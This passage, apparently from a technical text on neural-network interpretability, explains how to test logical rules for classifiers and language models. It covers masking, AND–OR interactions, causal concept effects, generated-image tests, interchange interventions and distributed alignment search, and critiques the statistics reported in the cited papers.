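Suppose the investigator collects 200 new images with an oven alone, and people confirm which objects each one shows. The network returns "kitchen" for 142 of them, or 71%. The rate for the original 20 photographs was similar, at 70%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 48% to 85%, so the network might have been evenly split. With 200 images, the interval runs from 64% to 77%. The kitchen rule predicts "not kitchen" for all 200 and is right about only 58, so it is wrong for this combination, however well it does in the other seven rows.

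The rival rule "oven OR fridge" does better here but is still wrong about those 58 images. Something other than the three objects must separate them from the 142 images, and comparing the two groups is a good way to look for it.

Editing also lets researchers compare two versions of one photograph. The kitchen rule predicts that erasing a fridge changes the answer to "not kitchen" unless an oven and a sink both remain. Both the predicted change and the predicted lack of change test the rule. If erasing the fridge from a photograph with all three objects changes the answer, the rule has failed in the row with an oven and a sink but no fridge.

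### Rules from masked photographs

Masking is cheap, because one photograph with k marked objects has 2ᵏ masked versions. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, use it to find rules for image classifiers. For a single image, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of objects and blur everything outside it, with a soft edge so that a sharp outline doesn't give an object away.
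2. Call the set sufficient if the network's score for the class is at least 95% of its score for the full image.
3. Call a sufficient set minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A beam search looks for these sets by starting from a fully blurred image and revealing one object at a time.
4. Join the image's minimal sets with OR.

If a network follows the kitchen rule, a photograph with all three objects should have two minimal sets, {fridge} and {oven, sink}. If the search returned {fridge} and {oven}, that result would support "oven OR fridge" instead.

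To summarise a whole class, Vasu and colleagues use a greedy cover. The program picks the minimal set that occurs in the most images of the class, removes those images, and repeats until every image has a set. For the street and bedroom classes, about 20 sets covered roughly 85% of new images. A set that covers bedrooms may also occur in images of other classes, so they also build one ordered list for all classes. Each entry pairs a set of objects with a class, and the first entry that fits an image decides its class.

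The experiments tested a convolutional network (VGG-19) and a vision transformer (ViT-B) on ten scene classes from ADE20K and on Pascal-Parts, whose labels mark parts of objects.

| Data set | Network | Decisions matched by the list | Score with only one minimal set visible | Score with all minimal-set objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 99% of original | 11% of original |
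| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 103% | 31% |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 96% | 22% |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 96% | 34% |

A single minimal set preserves nearly all of the score largely because the search selects sets that do. The list is the harder test because it has to work across images. On Pascal-Parts, it matches only about half of the decisions.

The 103% means that ViT-B's score rose, on average, when most of the scene disappeared. Vasu and colleagues explain that a removed object can be evidence for another class. The search could not find a rule that captures this, such as "kitchen if oven AND NOT bed", because it assumes that revealing more objects never lowers the score and its formulas have no NOT.

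Vasu and colleagues also report that the list explains about 85% of the network's behaviour, a figure they get by dividing 75.7% by the network's accuracy of roughly 90%. But 75.7% is already the list's fidelity to the network, so it needs no correction. By their calculation, a list that matched every one of the network's decisions would score 111%. The division would also be wrong if 75.7% were the list's accuracy on the true labels, because the list and the network could then agree on anything from 65.7% to 85.7% of images.

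Their formula for "bedroom" needs care too. Its main terms are:

*bed (26%) OR (wall AND bed) (25%) OR (wall AND background) (7%) OR (wall AND sofa) (5%) OR wall (4%) OR (wall AND floor AND bed) (3%)*

Each percentage in Vasu and colleagues' formula is the share of bedroom images in which that set of concepts is minimal. In the 25% with "wall AND bed", the bed alone was not enough. This differs from an ordinary OR, where "bed" would make "wall AND bed" redundant and the whole formula would reduce to "bed OR wall", which is true of almost any indoor photograph. The formula tallies results from separate images, so nobody can use it to calculate the output for a new one.

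The tally still shows that in at least a quarter of the bedrooms, revealing only the bed did not preserve 95% of the score. The network may have kept returning "bedroom" for those images, because an image can lose 10% of its score and keep its label. The label can also change when an image keeps 95% of its score, if another class overtakes it. Anyone testing a rule for decisions should record each masked image's label as well as its score.

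### AND–OR interactions

Masked versions can also show how much a combination of concepts adds beyond its members' separate contributions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, measure this with AND–OR interactions. Let v(T) be the network's score when the concepts in the set T are visible and the others are masked. The AND effect of a set S is

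I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. For two concepts this becomes

I_and(oven, sink) = v(oven, sink) − v(oven) − v(sink) + v(neither)

Suppose the score is 0.1 with neither object visible, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The AND effect is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Each object alone adds 0.1 to the starting score of 0.1, so their separate effects would give 0.3 for the pair. The remaining 0.6 appears only when both are visible.

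A network that outputs 1 or 0 according to the kitchen rule has exactly three AND effects: +1 for the fridge, +1 for the oven and sink together, and −1 for all three, which prevents double counting. The rule "oven OR fridge" gives +1 for each object and −1 for the pair, so the effects can distinguish the two rules.

An OR effect contributes whenever at least one concept in the set is visible. Its formula starts from the full image and masks concepts:

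I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N without T)

where N is the set of all the concepts. The method splits each score into an AND part and an OR part and applies each formula to its own part, so the 0.6 above holds only if the whole score goes to the AND part. Ren and colleagues choose the split that minimises the sum of the absolute effects, but this doesn't always settle the matter. In the example, an AND effect of 0.6 and separate effects of 0.1 for each object add up to 0.8. An AND effect of 0.7 and an OR effect of 0.1, with no separate effects, also add up to 0.8 and reproduce all four scores.

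The AND effect also depends on the scale of the score, so anyone who reports one has to state the scale. Ren and colleagues use log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in their experiments. If the probability is 0.1 with neither concept present, 0.25 with either one alone and 0.5 with both, the AND effect is 0.1 on the probability scale and exactly zero on the log-odds scale.

#### What "universal matching" proves

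According to the universal matching theorem, the effects reproduce the network's score on every masked version of the input:

v(S) = v(nothing) + Σ I_and(T) + Σ I_or(T)

The first sum runs over the non-empty sets T that lie inside S, and the second over the sets that share at least one concept with S. The equation holds for any function, so it does not show that the network reasons with ANDs and ORs.

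If the whole score is put into the AND part, substituting the formula for I_and into the first sum makes each score v(L) appear once for every set T that contains L and lies inside S, with alternating signs. If S has m more concepts than L, the total coefficient of v(L) is Σ (−1)ᵏ C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of those m concepts. This equals (1 − 1)ᵐ, which is zero unless m = 0, so every score cancels except v(S). The calculation for the OR part is similar.

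This argument holds wherever the scores come from. For example, four arbitrary scores could be 0.7 for neither object, 0.3 for the oven alone, 0.4 for the sink alone and 0.1 for both. The effects are then −0.4 for the oven, −0.3 for the sink and 0.1 for the pair, and adding them to the baseline of 0.7 reproduces all four scores exactly. With n concepts there are 2ⁿ scores and at least as many adjustable terms, so the terms can always match the scores exactly.

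#### How many terms are enough

The empirical claim is that a few terms nearly match all the scores. Ren and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of large effects grows roughly as n², far slower than 2ⁿ. The theorem requires the average score to rise as more of the input becomes visible, and not to fall too quickly under masking. It also requires the network to have no interactions above a certain size, which assumes part of the conclusion.

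*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) reports the most recent measurements, which cover image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. For most of these models, the researchers masked ten image patches or ten words and phrases, which gives 2,048 possible AND and OR effects per input. The average number of large effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model. With only the 100 largest effects, the formula reproduced the scores on all masked versions with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

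That is good evidence that these networks respond to masking in a simple way, because a table of random numbers would normally need far more terms. It is weaker evidence that they combine concepts logically, because a network that just added up ten separate contributions would need only ten terms, with no AND or OR over several concepts. R² can also be high when the formula omits the combination that matters. In the oven and sink example, the best fit without an AND term has an R² of 0.78, even though the network's score is high only when both objects are visible. Reporting how far R² falls without the multi-concept terms would directly measure how much the logical combinations contribute to the fit.

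Each set of effects is also specific to one input, but a rule has to hold across inputs. Zhang and colleagues examined this using labelled parts of faces and motorbikes. The 100 most common effects covered 83.0% of the large effects in an average face and 68.7% in an average motorbike. They also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a data set. More than 70% of the effect of single patches appeared in both networks, but only about a third of the effect of six-patch combinations did. A rule with a long conjunction may therefore fail to hold when a network of the same design is trained again.

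Both papers come from the same group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so independent replication would strengthen the case. Zhang and colleagues describe AND–OR interactions as one possible representation, not as fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

### Causal concept effects

A causal concept effect is the change in a network's output when somebody changes a concept. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define the average effect of changing concept C from c to c′ as

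CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where f(X) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and E is the average over inputs. The expression do(C = c) means that somebody sets the concept to c, as opposed to selecting inputs that already have that value. The individual effect, ICaCE, is the output for the changed version of one input minus the output for the original.

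Setting a concept in the input can give a very different answer from selecting inputs that already have it. In the original kitchen data, the network returned "kitchen" for 80% of photographs with a sink and 12% of those without one. But if we hold the oven and fridge fixed, adding a sink raises the rate by only 4 to 25 percentage points, about 10 on average. Most of the 68-point gap arises because photographs with sinks tend to have ovens and fridges too.

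The true effect is hard to measure in ordinary text, because nobody has the job application that the same person would have written after a different education. Toker and colleagues solve this by controlling how the texts are generated. They built three data sets, in which a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from forum posts, or an applicant's quality from a personal statement. For each data set, they wrote a structural causal model, which lists the concepts and gives an equation for computing each one from the concepts that influence it and a random term. The language model GPT-4o then writes each text from the concept values, a persona and a template.

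To make the changed version, the program keeps the random terms, persona and template, changes one concept, and updates every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o writes the text again, with its own randomness switched off. Human reviewers found that the texts were fluent and expressed the intended concept values.

LIBERTy then compares the effects that an explanation method estimates with the measured ones. The error distance averages three measures of the gap between them, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness compares two concept changes at a time. It is the share of class probabilities for which the explanation correctly identifies the change with the larger effect, so guessing would score about 0.5. The table shows averages for individual texts:

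| How the method estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| finds a similar text with the changed concept, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| finds a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| finds a text with a similar general meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| has a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| erases the concept from the network's activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

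The best method put about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order. It did much better on DeBERTa (0.16 and 0.88), the same kind of network the method uses for matching, than on GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70).

The poor result for edits by a language model is surprising because such edits did best on CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews for which people wrote the changed versions. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both make the smallest edit that expresses the new concept, so methods scored well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. In LIBERTy, changing a concept also changes whatever that concept affects.

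Changing one concept can also change others that depend on it, which can interfere with testing a rule. In the job data, gender influences an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. Changing the gender therefore changes these concepts too, so a classifier that uses only education would show an effect of gender. LIBERTy measures this total effect correctly, but a row of a truth table requires the other concepts to stay fixed. To test "outstanding if degree AND long experience", the investigator needs pairs of texts that differ in one of these concepts but not the other.

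LIBERTy also scores concepts one at a time, so its averages cannot distinguish AND from OR. But its data sets record every concept value before and after each change. An investigator could use these values to sort the texts into the rows of a truth table, then count how often a proposed rule matches the classifier's output in each row.

### Tests on generated images

Image generators can supply pictures of a concept for which no labelled photographs exist. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses them to test text labels for neurons. Given a label such as "submarine", the generator makes a set of images, and CoSy compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control photographs. One score is the AUC, here the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. The other is the difference between the two average activations,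 divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output neurons with known classes. In four networks, the AUC averaged 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random labels. The neurons responded slightly more strongly to generated images of their class than to real ones, but the two ranges of responses overlapped heavily. These images showed common objects, so the results may not hold for unusual combinations.

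For neurons in the second-to-last layer, labels from INVERT, a search method by Bykov and colleagues, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. Labels from MILAN, which describes neurons in free text, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. The comparison favours INVERT because INVERT chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN often gave labels such as "white areas", which are hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues also limited INVERT to single concepts, so they tested no logical formulas.

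Like precision, this kind of test can fail to detect that a label is too narrow, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets. A test of the kitchen rule would need a batch of images for each of the eight combinations of concepts, including those where the rule predicts "not kitchen".

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that rejects labels. The method keeps only neurons whose strongest activations are well above their median. It groups the image regions that activate each neuron most and uses a vision-language model to propose labels for each group. An image model then generates images for every label. The activation rate is the share of these images on which the neuron's activation exceeds the level it reaches on only 1% of ordinary images. For one neuron, the rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" but only 0.26 for "small round beards".

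On a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for the best earlier method. But they calculate this average after discarding the labels that scored below an initial average. Without this step, the average was 72.87%, so nearly half of the lead comes from discarding those labels. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to the earlier methods' labels.

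Discarding failures is reasonable when compiling a list of reliable labels, but not when testing a rule, because the failures are evidence against the rule. An investigator who generated images for all eight combinations, dropped the worst half and averaged the rest could report excellent agreement for a rule that is wrong about images with an oven and neither of the other two concepts.

The generator's training data also matter. When Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite images, the average rate was 75.45%, compared with 84.40% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial photographs.

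### Unnatural inputs and unintended changes

The main objection to all of these tests is that the changed input may differ from the original in more than the intended concept. It may look unlike anything in the training data, which makes the network's response weak evidence of how it responds to ordinary photographs. Other concepts may also change. Erasing a sink can remove the taps and part of the worktop, and a generator is likely to draw a kitchen around an oven if most of the ovens in its training images were in kitchens.

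Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that blurring can cause artefacts of this kind. They plan to replace it with inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible background. Artefacts can also affect AND effects, which depend on scores for heavily masked images. If the image with neither object visible had scored 0.3 instead of 0.1 in the earlier example, the AND effect would have been 0.8 instead of 0.6. A different style of masking could cause that difference with no change in the network.

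One reply is that a network's output on a strange image is still a fact about the network. Mu and Andreas's image of a corridor with an igloo in it was unrealistic, but it exposed a real weakness in their classifier. Whether such a failure refutes a rule depends on which inputs the rule was meant to cover. If the kitchen rule is meant only for photographs of real homes, its failure on blurred fragments is a reason to investigate further but doesn't yet refute it.

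A second reply is to measure the side effects. Suppose 100 of the 200 lone-oven images are kitchens with the sink and any fridge erased, and the other 100 are living rooms and workshops with an oven pasted in. The network returns "kitchen" for 95 of the edited kitchens and 47 of the other rooms, which gives the same total of 142. The rule wrongly predicts "no" for many images in both groups, but predicting "yes" instead would work well only for the edited kitchens. The worktops and cupboards left in those images may explain the difference.

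Testing the network on the living rooms and workshops before the edit would help to explain these figures. If it returned "kitchen" for only 2 of them, pasting in the oven changed the answer in at least 45. It would also help to test the former kitchens after erasing the oven as well. If the network still returned "kitchen" for 60 of them, the background alone was enough for that answer in most of the group.

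The pasted oven might also have changed the answer because of its visible edges. To test this, the editor can make a sham edit, which alters the image in the same way without changing any concept in the rule. For example, the editor might paste in a wardrobe of the same size or replace an existing oven with another. If sham edits change the answer in 8% of rooms and real edits change it in 10%, that is weak evidence that the concept matters. If real edits change it in 45%, the difference is hard to attribute to the editing itself.

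Other checks compare the new images with ordinary ones:

- People label every concept again after the edit, without knowing the network's output. This catches a sink that the generator added or a fridge that the editor failed to remove.
- The investigator makes edited images for a common combination, such as an oven and a sink, and compares the network's answers with those for real photographs. If it returns "kitchen" for 95% of the photographs but only 60% of the edited images, the edits themselves are affecting the result.
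- The investigator applies the distance measure of Schmalwasser and colleagues to the edited and the real images. A distance near zero suggests that the network processes both kinds in much the same way.

Real photographs of rare combinations avoid editing artefacts, but they too can contain unintended differences. A room with an oven and no sink may be a showroom or a pottery studio, and the network may respond to the price tags or the clay. Agreement between methods is therefore more convincing than a large sample from one of them. Blurring, pasting and collecting real photographs tend to go wrong in different ways, so if all three give a rate of about 70% for lone ovens, a shared artefact is an unlikely explanation.

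Some concepts can't be changed without changing others. An editor cannot add a double oven to a room while keeping it free of ovens. No method can fill the truth table row "double oven but no oven", including changing the network's internal activations, because no input corresponds to it. The investigator should remove such rows and not count them as untested combinations.

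## Testing the intermediate steps inside the network

The kitchen rule and the alternative rule "(oven OR fridge) AND (sink OR fridge)" give the same output for every photograph, but they have different intermediate variables. An investigator can therefore tell them apart by changing values inside the network.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention needs an alignment map, which says which part of the network's internal state carries which intermediate variable. That part, the site, might be a single neuron or a whole layer. If the map says that a group of neurons carries "oven OR fridge", the test has five steps:

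1. Choose two photographs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activations at the site.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the site with the recorded activations and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Work out what the rule returns if "oven OR fridge" takes its value from the source and everything else comes from the base.
5. Compare the two outputs.

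Suppose the base shows only a sink and the source shows only a fridge. With oven, sink and fridge in that order, the base is (0, 1, 0) and the source is (0, 0, 1). Without a swap, the network returns "not kitchen" for the base.

- If the site carries "oven OR fridge", the swap brings in a 1. "Sink OR fridge" is already 1 in the base, so the output should change to "kitchen".
- If the site carries "oven AND sink", the swap brings in a 0, which is also its value in the base. The base has no fridge, so the output should stay "not kitchen".

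One pair isn't enough to identify the variable, because swapping a site that carries only "fridge" would also change this output to "kitchen". A second pair, with the same source but a base that has none of the objects, can distinguish the two possibilities. Here, swapping "fridge" should give "kitchen", but swapping "oven OR fridge" should not, since "sink OR fridge" is still 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one the rule predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it for one variable as

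IIA = (1/n²) × Σ (1 if the two outputs are equal, otherwise 0)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of a base and a source from n inputs. With many inputs, researchers use a random sample of pairs. If the IIA is 1 over all pairs for a variable, swapping the site always has the effect that the rule predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network in this sense.

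Researchers rarely know in advance which part of the network to test. In the 2021 version of the method, Geiger and colleagues treat each possible alignment map as a separate hypothesis and test many of them.

### The score of a site that carries nothing

If the chosen site has no effect on the output, the network still gives its ordinary answer for the base input after every swap. This answer matches the prediction whenever the swap should change nothing.

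For "oven AND sink", the swap should usually leave the output unchanged. It should change the output only if the base photograph has no fridge and the source photograph has a different value of "oven AND sink". Of the eight concept combinations, three have no fridge and a value of 0. Each can be paired with the two sources whose value is 1, which gives 6 pairs. The only combination with no fridge and a value of 1 is an oven with a sink, and pairing it with the six sources whose value is 0 gives another 6. Only 12 of the 64 ordered pairs should therefore change the output, so a site that carries no information, where the swap never changes the output, still scores 52/64, or 81.25%.

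This baseline depends on the variable:

| Variable swapped | Formula it belongs to | Pairs that should change the output | IIA of a site that carries nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven AND sink | kitchen rule | 12 of 64 | 81.25% |
| fridge | kitchen rule | 24 of 64 | 62.5% |
| oven OR fridge | rival | 16 of 64 | 75% |
| sink OR fridge | rival | 16 of 64 | 75% |
| the output itself | both | 30 of 64 | 53.1% |

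An IIA of 78% is well above the baseline for "fridge" but below the baseline for "oven AND sink". Comparing the raw scores of variables from two rival formulas can therefore favour the variable whose swaps change its formula's output less often. A site can also score below the baseline. For example, a site that carries "oven AND sink" has an IIA of 44/64, or 68.75%, when tested for "oven OR fridge".

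The investigator should therefore report the pairs that should change the output separately from the rest. For "oven AND sink", a swap at a site that carries nothing gives the right output for none of the 12 pairs that should change and for all 52 of the others. A swap at a site that carries the variable gives the right output for all 64. The investigator needs both results because, with only two possible answers, any disturbance that flips the output counts as a success on the 12 pairs. A swap that scrambled the network could do well on those pairs, but it would fail on many of the 52.

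For pairs drawn at random from the 1,000 real photographs used earlier, the baseline changes again, and a site that carries no relevant information would score 75.7% for "oven AND sink". Choosing pairs so that half should change the output lowers the baseline to 50%, which makes the overall score easier to interpret.

### A network that is right on every input

Like the digit-adding network described earlier, a small example by Geiger and colleagues is right on every input but fails the internal test. It computes "p AND q" from two stored values:

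h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when p and q are both 1, and 0.55 or less for the other three inputs, so the network is correct on all four.

The hypothesis is that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping h₁ gives the rule p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". The network now has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, for a sum of 0.95, and returns "false". The 16 ordered pairs for each of the two variables give 32 swaps, and the network's output is wrong after 6 of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

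It is a coincidence that this equals the baseline for "oven AND sink". Here only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the output, so sites that carry no relevant information would score 75%. The network gets 4 of those 8 right (50%) and 22 of the other 24 (92%). These separate scores are more informative than the overall 81.25%, which is only two swaps above the 75% baseline.

The result counts against the hypothesis even though the swap produced a state that no ordinary input can cause, since none of the four inputs gives both h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5. If h₁ contributed only p, as hypothesized, an h₁ from any input with p = 1 would work equally well, but the swapped one did not.

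Geiger and colleagues repair the network with interchange intervention training, which adjusts the weights so that the output after a swap moves towards the rule's prediction. A single update raises the 0.45 to about 0.50 and lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.95, along with a few other small changes. The IIA rises from 81.25% to 100%, and the answers on the four ordinary inputs stay the same. Because the weights barely change, this also shows how sensitive IIA can be when a network works close to its threshold. The training is a way to build a network that follows a rule rather than to test an existing one.

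### Distributed alignment search

A low IIA may mean that the rule is wrong, or only that the investigator looked in the wrong place. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for "p AND q". It stores

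h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and returns "true" if the sum is greater than 1.8. It is correct on all four inputs, but h₁ doesn't carry p. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network returns "false" where the rule predicts "true".

These two stored values are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates equal to p and q. If we swap the first coordinate and then reapply the rotation, the network is in the state it would have for (1, 1), and it returns "true". With this alignment map, the IIA is 100%.

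Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. Let R be a rotation matrix for the activations at one place in the network, and let M be a list with a 1 for each rotated coordinate assigned to the variable and a 0 for every other. The state after a swap is

h = R⁻¹[(1 − M) ∘ R·h_base + M ∘ R·h_source]

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In words, the method rotates both states, takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back. It then compares the network's output with the rule's prediction and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's own weights don't change. The investigator chooses the layer and the number of coordinates, and repeats the search for other choices.

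In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. DAS found alignments for these two variables with an IIA of up to 1.00 in the first layer, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.60. A different hypothesis, that the network carries forward the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step, never scored above 0.55.

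Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses the rotation R that maximises interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so the score needs to be checked on pairs not used in the search. The published figures are for the training pairs and come from the best of three runs. A rotation with thousands of adjustable values can find partial alignments even in large untrained networks, so limits are needed on which alignment maps are allowed.

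#### A stored relation or its ingredients

A high IIA for "oven AND sink" does not show that the network has already combined the two concepts at that site. The site could store "oven" and "sink" separately, with a later layer combining them. Swapping the whole site would then copy both values and produce the same output as if the site had stored the conjunction.

Geiger and colleagues addressed this by searching the aligned coordinates for a smaller part that encodes only one input to the relation. In the network that compares pairs, they looked for the identity of the first object within the coordinates for "the first pair matches". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was at most 0.51, about chance, so the network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

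A language model gave the opposite result. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. The proposed rule checks whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car", and reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. DAS found a perfect alignment for both variables. But it also found the identity of the first word within the coordinates for "the word entails the other word", with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Those coordinates stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The rule still predicted the effect of every swap, but the claim that BERT had computed the relation by that layer was wrong.

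### Price ranges in Alpaca

The networks in these experiments were small or trained for the task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a general language model with seven billion parameters. They prompted Alpaca to answer "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts, and it was correct 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. They searched for each algorithm's variables at several layers and word positions, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

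| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the range itself, as one value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

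The midpoint and bracket algorithms scored only about 0.1 above their baselines, although their scores of 0.70 and 0.72 could look fairly good. The boundary algorithms scored about 0.4 above their baselines. Wu and colleagues explain that the baselines differ because the swaps should flip the answer more often for some algorithms than for others.

The two boundary algorithms are compatible. "Left and right boundary" is a conjunction of two checks, and a network that performs both also fits "left boundary", which requires only one. The slightly lower score for two variables is therefore no reason to prefer the simpler algorithm. Wu and colleagues suggest that the score is lower because aligning two variables at once is harder.

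Each of the four figures is the best result across many layers and positions and three runs, so selection inflates them somewhat. The alignments also held up in new conditions, which is stronger evidence. An alignment learned for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 in that range and 0.95 for prices between $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA for both boundaries was still 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the prompt, or when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In an untrained network of the same design, the best alignment scored 69%, little better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and the score fell to 0% in each of the new conditions.

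The ideal algorithms never make mistakes, so Alpaca's errors lower their scores. The IIA for both boundaries was 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on prompts it got wrong. Wu and colleagues take the 0.71 as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it errs, but narrowly misses the right answer. A rule that modelled the errors could test this directly.

### Finding where an alignment fails

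An IIA of 0.86 or 0.78 could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right for all inputs or exactly right for only some of them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs to find out which. Their main example has the same form as the kitchen rule.

They trained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, on sequences of six tokens. The correct answer was "(a AND b) OR c", where

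- a is true if the third and fifth tokens differ,
- b is true if the first and sixth tokens differ,
- c is true if the second and fourth tokens are the same.

Each prompt began with five solved examples. Training used only the sequences and the correct answers, so the model was free to compute "(a OR c) AND (b OR c)" instead. It reached an accuracy of 99.7%. (The main text gives 20,000 as the size of the data set, whereas the appendix gives 2,048 training examples.)

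#### The missing variable

Li and colleagues started with a deliberately crude hypothesis that contains only the final output. DAS found the output almost perfectly at the last position, as one would expect. It also found a partial alignment earlier, at position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then examined this site as follows:

1. They kept only inputs that the model answers correctly.
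2. They swapped the site between every pair of inputs, in both directions.
3. They drew a graph with a link between two inputs if both swaps gave the predicted output.
4. They searched for a large group of inputs, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. The search starts from well-connected inputs and adds one input at a time.
5. They trained a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

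"a AND b" was false for most inputs in the largest bucket and true for most inputs outside it. When "a AND b" is false, the correct answer is c. The site had therefore appeared to represent the whole output because it carried c, and the hypothesis lacked a variable for "a AND b".

A calculation supports this reading. If the site carries only c, the model's output after a swap combines c from the source with "a AND b" from the base, while the hypothesis predicts the source's complete answer. The two differ only if c is false in the source and "a AND b" differs between the inputs. When all eight input combinations are equally common, this happens for 12 of the 64 source-base pairs, so the IIA should be 81.25%, close to the observed 78%. A site that carries nothing would score 53.1%.

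Li and colleagues report a high IIA within both buckets and a low IIA between them. The high IIA within the bucket where "a AND b" is true means little, because the answer to every input there is "true" and no swap within the bucket should change it. The informative results are the high IIA within the other bucket, where the answer varies with c, and the low IIA between buckets.

They then added "*a* AND *b*" to the hypothesis and searched for it. DAS found it almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7, with a weaker signal at position 78 in layer 5. Sorting the inputs by swaps at the weaker site gave a bucket in which *a* is always false, suggesting that *a* was the next missing variable. A separate search found *a* at the same site, and *c* at position 77 in layer 7, where the investigation had begun.

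Li and colleagues conclude from these results that the model computes "(a AND b) OR c" rather than the rival formula. The near-perfect alignment for "a AND b" is good evidence. A site that stored only "a OR c" and "b OR c" could not have produced it, because when c is true, both are true regardless of a and b. But the paper reports searches only for a, b, c and "a AND b", not for the rival's variables. Searching for "a OR c" with the same effort would have allowed a direct comparison. It would also help to look for a and b separately within the site for "a AND b", as Geiger and colleagues did with the pairs of words.

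#### Entity binding and factual recall

Li and colleagues also applied the method to two pretrained models. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant sentence in the list. If so, replacing the internal state at the end of the question with the state from another prompt should make the model name the person in the original list at the other prompt's position.

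The model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of the pairs in the graph were linked. The main bucket contained questions about the first three sentences and the last one. The hypothesis failed for the six in between, as earlier researchers had found by checking each position by hand. Selecting new prompts for the bucket by position gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them by sparse autoencoder features gave 98%. The high scores are meaningful here because, if the four positions are equally common, three quarters of the swaps within the bucket should change the answer, so a site that carries no relevant information would score about 25%.

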